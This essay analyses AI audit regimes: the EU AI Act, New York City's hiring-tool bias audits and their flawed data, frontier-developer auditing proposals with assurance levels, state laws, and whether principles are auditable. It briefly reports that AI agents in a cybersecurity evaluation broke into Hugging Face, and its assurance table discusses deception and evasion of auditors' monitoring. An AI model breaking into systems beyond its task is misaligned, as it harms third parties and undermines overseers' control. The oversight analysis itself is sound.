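Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the 2026 amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time. A small developer can reasonably share her frustration, because it has to interpret words such as "appropriate" in seven articles, build a quality management system and compile a long technical file before it earns anything from the tool. The EU concedes in the amending regulation that the burden has been heavier than expected.

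However, according to the regulation, that burden comes from late standards and slow national authorities, which suggests that the first remedy is to finish the standards. Developers of most stand-alone systems also avoid the cost and delay of an outside assessment. The amendments let smaller companies use simpler documents. A careful developer of hiring software would do many of the tasks anyway, such as testing for bias and recording where data came from. Raposo is right that the amendments left the main requirements for stand-alone systems almost unchanged.

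Other critics object that the Act relies too much on self-assessment. Many medical devices need an outside check before sale, but a system that can lead to someone losing their job does not. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and signs the declaration, so the pre-sale check is essentially an internal audit backed by legal penalties.

Defenders can answer that those penalties matter, because a manager who signs a false declaration exposes the company to a fine and a recall, which cannot be imposed under Microsoft's or ISO's rules. Sending every hiring, education and credit system to a notified body could also create long queues, since few assessors have the necessary skills. EU lawmakers also kept a useful safeguard. According to the law firm Cooley, they rejected a Commission proposal to stop registering systems whose providers consider them exempt, so authorities can still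 see who has claimed an exemption.

The defence depends on authorities that are willing and able to investigate. Early in 2026 several countries had not yet designated theirs, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, and the Commission had missed the deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Until authorities start inspecting technical files, customers will struggle to distinguish carelessly assessed systems from well-assessed ones, since both will carry the CE mark.

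## A required audit of one measure: New York City's hiring law

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of the CV tool chooses its own fairness metric and threshold, and no outsider has to read the results before the tool goes on sale. New York City's Local Law 144 instead specifies the metric, which is the impact ratio. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has calculated that ratio within the past year and the employer has published the results.

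The argument for this approach is that a company free to choose its own tests can pick one it expects to pass. If every auditor has to report the same number, applicants can compare employers, and employers have a reason to demand fairer software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the law's "theory of change" and notes that no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it depends on publicity to change employers' behavior.

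### What employers have to do

The city passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, explains the main duties.

The auditor cannot be the employer or the tool's developer. For each sex, each race or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio. For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of a selection rate. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

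The employer posts a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different process. The employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability, so most people can be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying.

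Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 every day, but note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

The city cannot fine an employer under this law for a low ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page lists what people can report: a missing audit, summary or notice. Complaints about discrimination itself go to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

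### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to help decide who advances in hiring or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. In DCWP's rules, this means one of three things:

- The tool's output is the only factor, as when CV software alone picks the people to interview.
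- The output counts for more than any other factor.
- The output overrules a human decision, as when recruiters choose ten applicants and the software then removes some of them.

The law clearly covers the CV tool if an employer interviews only applicants who score above a cut-off. If another employer gives equal weight to the tool's score and a recruiter's rating, the law doesn't cover the tool, because the score no longer counts for more than any other factor. A low score could still keep someone from getting an interview.

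Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way for anyone to challenge it. They also observe that an applicant could encounter the same software at two companies but be protected by an audit at only one.

### The impact ratio when data are missing

The 0.80 minimum that is often used comes from the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the process disadvantages the group. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal definition of discrimination.

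*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the limit.

Now suppose that another 50 people applied without stating their sex. The auditor has to report how many such applicants there were but leaves them out of the calculation, so the published ratio is still 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues work out how far the true selection rate could be from the published one by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to a single group:

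selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be between 40/150 (if the tool rejected them all) and 90/150 (if it selected them all). The table also includes a milder assumption, that half of the 50 were women and half were men, as among the known applicants. The men's rate stays at 0.5 throughout because the method changes one group at a time.

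| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| All women, none selected | 40/150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 25 women, none selected | 40/125 = 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 25 women, all selected | 65/125 = 0.52 | 1.04 |
| All women, all selected | 90/150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |

A ratio of 1.20 cannot appear in an audit, because the law divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. Women would be that group here, so the men's ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. The published 0.8 could therefore hide a serious disadvantage for women or a slight one for men.

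The employer knows how many of the 50 the tool selected, even if it doesn't know their sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish this figure, which can narrow the range of possible ratios but may still leave the exact ratio unknown. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, and all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 60/150 and the ratio would be 0.8 again. But if the 20 were all men and the 30 rejected applicants were all women, the ratio would be 0.53.

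### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and three universities. They tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so they searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, looked through auditors' websites, and compared their list with other researchers' lists. Finding and processing the audits took them hundreds of hours. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

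Researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They saved permanent copies because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. For 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, they also found one from 2024. The other employers may have broken the rule on yearly audits or stopped using the tool.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. This is compatible with the finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of the ratios in 13 distinct reports were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it among the 53%.

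Auditors also disagreed about the formula. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because each group's rate is supposed to be divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, and concerned tools made by HireVue. Because of how DCI combined data, it sometimes divided by a different group's rate. In the only other case, the auditor seemed to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing which rate to divide by, but then published a ratio for one of them.

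Missing data were a much bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, unknown applicants far outnumbered known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants came from one group, compared with 28% if they resembled the known applicants.

The researchers accept that the first assumption is unlikely to hold, but they prefer it because it requires the fewest guesses and because earlier research suggests that people who leave these questions blank differ from those who answer. The 70% is best read as an outer limit, and the 28% still allows for the tool having rejected every unknown applicant in the group, so neither figure is an estimate of the share of results that are discriminatory. But an auditor who publishes a ratio of 0.85 with thousands of applicants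 missing has not shown that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

#### Invented and borrowed data

Auditors should normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, they may use test data, but the summary must explain how the test data were obtained. About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell.

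Some of the test data were useless for detecting bias. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a Python function that generates random numbers. With enough invented applicants, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 however biased the tool is, because the tool does not affect the scores. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

An audit based on historical data may include few or none of the employer's own applicants, because the auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include some of the same results. This may well be legal, but someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell from such an audit how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

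For tools that give scores, the impact ratio based on the median can differ from the ratio at the employer's cut-off. In the earlier example of the CV tool, women had an impact ratio of 0.75 at the cut-off. If 535 of the 1,000 men and 465 of the 1,000 women scored above the median, an auditor who treated the software as a scoring tool would report a ratio of 0.87, even though the employer did not use the median to make decisions. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores, which would cover whatever cut-off an employer chose.

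Companies still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

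### "Null compliance"

Wright and colleagues studied the law from the applicant's side a few months after it took effect. They asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one, and they don't conclude that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Or it might have done an audit and decided not to publish the results. Some of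 these explanations are lawful and others are not, but an outsider can't tell which one applies.

An employer whose audit finds a low ratio has a strong reason not to publish it, because it could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish audits to comply with a local law. The published ratios are therefore probably higher than those for all the tools in use, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why so many published ratios were above 0.8.

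Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on how human recruiters then treated them, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for those recruiters.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

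In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The state auditors tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. An applicant who did reach DCWP would still need to know that the employer had used a covered tool, which is hard to find out if the employer has published nothing.

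DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but made little use of either.

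The 17 are potential violations, and a proper investigation might clear some of them. Even so, the gap between one and 17 is too large to explain by disagreement over a few borderline cases. The sample came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU, so the review could not have caught an employer that should have published an audit but hadn't.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because an agency that rarely looks for violations and doesn't receive most of its complaints is likely to see little evidence. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, consult the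 technology office, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the state auditors had found.

Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the firm whose audits contained most of the ratios above 1. DCI sells audits under this law, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

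### Enforcement since the audit

The city has since become more willing to act against companies. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over DCWP in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's plans for AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

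New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. More staff and a more assertive commissioner should help with employers that publish poor audits. They will help less with employers that publish nothing, unless DCWP, which now waits for complaints, starts looking for violations itself.

### What the city gained by choosing one number

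Unlike the other frameworks, the law produced a public set of results that outsiders can check. A developer's technical file under the EU's AI Act goes to the authorities on request, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't include any test results. In New York, researchers could combine the figures from 116 audits into one dataset and show where the audits went wrong. They could calculate the effect of missing data because the law requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out. They found the 54% of audits with impossible ratios because the formula was fixed, so anyone could see that the auditors hadn't followed it.

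The fixed formula also gives applicants and regulators less information than it seems to. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. The 2% exclusion often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, and when auditors include such small groups, a few missing answers can change the ratio drastically. An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and it can conflict with other measures of fairness. The law requires no action after a bad result, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 every year and still comply, though it would risk a discrimination claim.

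But many of the law's failures had little to do with its use of a single measure. Employers could decide that they were exempt, nobody collected the audits, and the city barely checked them. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish every audit in one place in a standard format. A city could make these changes and still use the impact ratio. Registration would not catch an employer that wrongly considered itself exempt, so the law would also need a tighter definition of a covered tool.

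Changing the measure itself would be harder. Auditors could report ratios at the employer's real cut-off and add a range for missing data, but applicants would find the results more difficult to read. Reporting "between 0.53 and 1.20" is more honest than reporting "0.80", but much less useful to someone deciding whether to apply for a job.

Two states have since passed laws on hiring tools, but neither requires a bias audit (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires only notices. Courts there may take an employer's testing for bias into account in a discrimination case. An applicant rejected by the CV tool in Connecticut will be entitled to know the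 tool's name, its purpose and where its data came from, but not how often it selects women.

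## Outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models

New York's bias audits cover hiring tools that employers already use, but a frontier developer's model can do damage before the company sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An audit limited to the products OpenAI sells would not have covered that evaluation.

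Six months earlier, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors had argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should examine the whole company, including how it trains models, uses them internally and decides to release them. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in this work growing.

### Why testing the product is not enough

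An auditor can be right about a model and still wrong about the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four ways this could happen:

- The auditor tests the public chatbot, while staff use a riskier internal model that has wider permissions.
- The model stays the same, but after the audit the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- The model refuses a dangerous request in a single chat, but helps with it as part of an agent that works through many steps.
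- The company guards its public service well but keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on less secure computers. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

The proposal therefore has auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing power could reveal a large training run the company had not mentioned, and interviews could reveal that staff cut corners to meet launch dates.

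This kind of audit would do little for the applicants in the CV example. If the tool's developer had built it on a frontier model, an audit of the model's maker might show how well that company secures the model and prevents misuse, but not whether the tool gives women lower scores. The proposal also concentrates on closed models, and much of it does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, even if they are almost as capable.

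### Eight principles

Brundage and his co-authors base their proposal on eight principles:

1. The audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, breaches of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
2. It looks at the company as a whole.
3. The auditor states how much assurance the audit provides.
4. The company gives auditors as much confidential information as that level requires, under strict security.
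5. Monitoring continues, and a conclusion lapses when something it depended on changes.
6. Auditors are independent and have deep expertise.
7. Auditors choose their own tests and record them well enough for someone else to repeat them.
8. The company's board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary of its scope, level of assurance and conclusions.

Continuous monitoring would be the biggest change from ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors normally return once a year. Under the proposal, auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident could trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the company's systems for daily changes. However, nobody has agreed how large a change must be to invalidate an earlier conclusion.

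### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests one system, with its safety filters on and off; reads selected documents; interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
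| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Repeats some of the company's own tests; reads records of safety decisions; interviews staff in several departments; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has full access to all models and can examine any process; reviews major training runs and releases as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
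| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Works alongside other independent teams; checks hardware for tampering; makes unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An audit's level affects what its conclusion means. After a three-week AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, an auditor might confirm that the company had followed its own release procedure and that its test results were reproducible.

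Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Audits at either level are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive its auditors. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to address that, and governments might one day use AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China. But the proposal describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. It suggests that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

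Practice in December 2025 fell well short of most of this. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access and usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract. Developers took part voluntarily and sometimes didn't name their evaluators. Few assessments looked at how a company made safety decisions. The proposal counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. Access has improved since then, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work on the company's premises.

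### The developer's own framework as the yardstick

An auditor of a frontier developer also needs criteria, and the most obvious source is the developer's own published safety framework. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks typically describe dangerous capabilities that a model might acquire and the safeguards the company will apply if it does.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework, because with the right tools and access the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). An auditor could check whether the test results supported that decision and whether the promised safeguards were in place.

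However, the company under audit wrote these criteria and may have kept them vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this is by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores range from 0%, when a framework doesn't mention a practice, to 100%, when it meets the highest standard.

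Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close many of the gaps without new research. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and none set a measurable target for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. OpenAI's framework described security measures in detail for "High" capability but not for "Critical", so an auditor using that version would have had little to compare Astra's security with.

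Scores for audit varied widely.

| Developer | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver also scored zero on internal audit. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on external audit because it promised an annual check of its compliance with its framework.

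Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had run its tests on time and sent the results to the right people without assessing whether its safeguards were strong enough. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

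These scores are for documents, so a company with careful staff and a short framework would do badly. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, which helps explain how Anthropic could score 75% for such a restricted review. They work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, so G42's 90% calls for some caution. But they give reasons and quotations for every score, so readers can check the scores themselves.

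A strong framework also doesn't guarantee good conduct. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Outsiders could see that the model card was missing, but they would be much less likely to notice if a company skipped an internal test. This is a good reason to have an auditor even when the criteria are weak.

### Frameworks that have changed since

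Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic (2026) completely rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February. Version 3.0 introduced detailed safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it required an outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic considered the report "significantly redacted" and the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar.

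In April, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, covers how the company selects reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain.

The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. Both may be right. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so an annual audit would have to apply several sets of criteria, and a clean result would not show that the company had met its earlier promises. Anthropic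 does publish a log of its changes.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These documents would give auditors something to examine well before a release. OpenAI accepts that they will not soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

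### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and reporting deadlines for California's and New York's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
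|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, including an anonymous internal channel |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

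California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Without an audit, the state may also struggle to detect violations.

In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without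 meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes harms such as unfair CV screening.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to report "whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied with the requirements" for frameworks and public reports, including the requirement that the developer follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The report must state the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

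This is stronger than a voluntary review because the company cannot skip the audit or limit it to part of the law's requirements. But the Act does not define "substantially", and it sets no maximum level of risk. A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The developer can also relax a commitment if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that existing regulations generally contain few substantive standards for an auditor to apply.

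The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. A published finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers.

### Proposals in Congress

At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Daily Herald). By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR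 Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if that law required equivalent independent audits. It is unclear whether government evaluators would count.

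*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends private auditors under government supervision rather than government auditors, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. Still, government safety institutes in Britain and the United States have found faults in models before release, which developers then fixed.

### Secrecy, cost and scarce expertise

Developers have good reasons to worry about secrecy. Their weights and training methods are valuable, thieves have already stolen research from at least two frontier companies, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. An auditor who works for several developers might also pass one developer's secrets to another.

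Defenders of audits reply that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers. A developer can have auditors work on its premises, limit the most sensitive material to a few of them, and hold them to confidentiality agreements. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. Their reply seems reasonable for most documents, but redactions can hide embarrassing findings. The Illinois law requires a company to describe and justify its redactions, but the company can omit that explanation if it would reveal too much.

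Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and his co-authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Even $1 million is a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, though the estimates may not include senior engineers' time or the cost of delaying a release. If audits are voluntary, careless companies can avoid expenses that their more careful competitors take on, which is an argument for requiring audits of every frontier company.

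The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. An audit team may need experts in AI, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance, and many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. The proposal would let a lead auditor who owns no such shares hire specialists for narrow tasks, as long as the specialists disclose their holdings. It also calls for training academic researchers to join the teams. Illinois similarly lets auditors contract with technical experts instead of employing them. Relatively few companies are large enough to need an audit under its law, so the first audits will not require a large number of auditors.

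Auditors may also refuse the riskiest work for fear of lawsuits. A small firm could face a ruinous lawsuit if a developer's share price fell after a critical report, or if a model that had passed an audit later caused a disaster. Brundage and his co-authors suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They warn that protection that is too broad might mean neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for the harm.

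## Whether a principle can be turned into something an auditor can check

Most of the frameworks so far let the organisation decide how fair or safe its system has to be. New York's law fixes the metric but sets no minimum. Some critics argue that tighter drafting would not be enough, because nobody can audit a principle such as "AI should be fair", only a narrower criterion substituted for it.

### The argument that principles cannot be audited

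An auditor needs a criterion to compare the evidence against. Many criteria can fit the same principle, and a system can pass one and fail another. Choosing between them means deciding whose interests matter more, which an auditor has no authority to do.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) explains why the same principle is compatible with many different criteria. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which people interpret through their political and philosophical beliefs and can sincerely disagree about. Two companies may both endorse fairness and discover that they disagree only when each writes a specification. Each step from a principle to a practical requirement involves a new value choice that needs its own justification. The broad support for fairness that Jobin and colleagues found therefore doesn't justify any particular metric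 or threshold.

Medicine also works from broad principles, and many AI principles resemble its four classic ones. But doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and their profession has spent centuries working out what good conduct requires. Ethics committees and licensing boards rule on difficult cases, and patients can sue for malpractice. Mittelstadt found few equivalents in AI development, which left developers to interpret principles as they saw fit. The EU's AI Act has since added legal penalties but still leaves much of the interpretation to companies.

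*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies the argument to audits, noting that a company and its outside auditors may understand explainability or respect for autonomy differently. Even if they agreed, they would have little guidance on how to identify a principle in an algorithm. Verma and colleagues add that principles conflict, since openness about how a system works can weaken its security or reveal intellectual property. Vagueness is also a problem for engineers. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review of research on regulatory compliance in software, in which 255 studies reported a challenge and 96 of those included the abstractness of regulations.

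Mittelstadt still recommends independent ethical auditing alongside clear requirements. Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, is more hopeful and sees audits as a way to connect principles to practice, while accepting that auditors have not agreed on terms or methods. Auditors can identify some failures without an agreed definition of fairness. In one of Nandi's examples, MIT researchers tested three commercial programs that classified faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

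The argument is therefore too strong if it means that an auditor can never find a breach of a principle. It is much more convincing when reasonable definitions of the principle conflict, as they easily do for fairness.

### One hiring tool and four tests of fairness

Suppose the CV tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 500 applicants are suitable for the job, and in group B 200 are. The tool selects 80% of the suitable applicants in each group, 400 from A and 160 from B. If 80% of all the people it selects from each group are suitable, it selects 500 people from A and 200 from B in total.

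| Test | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool find the same share of suitable people? | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% | Pass |
| Are the people it selects equally likely to be suitable? | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% | Pass |
| Does it select the same share of all applicants? | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | Fail (impact ratio 0.4) |
| Does it wrongly select the same share of unsuitable people? | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% | Fail |

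There is a reason to use each test. A suitable applicant would probably care most about the first. An employer would care about the second, because passing it means that a selection is equally reliable for both groups. New York's law uses the third. The fourth shows that an unsuitable applicant from A is four times as likely as one from B to get an interview anyway.

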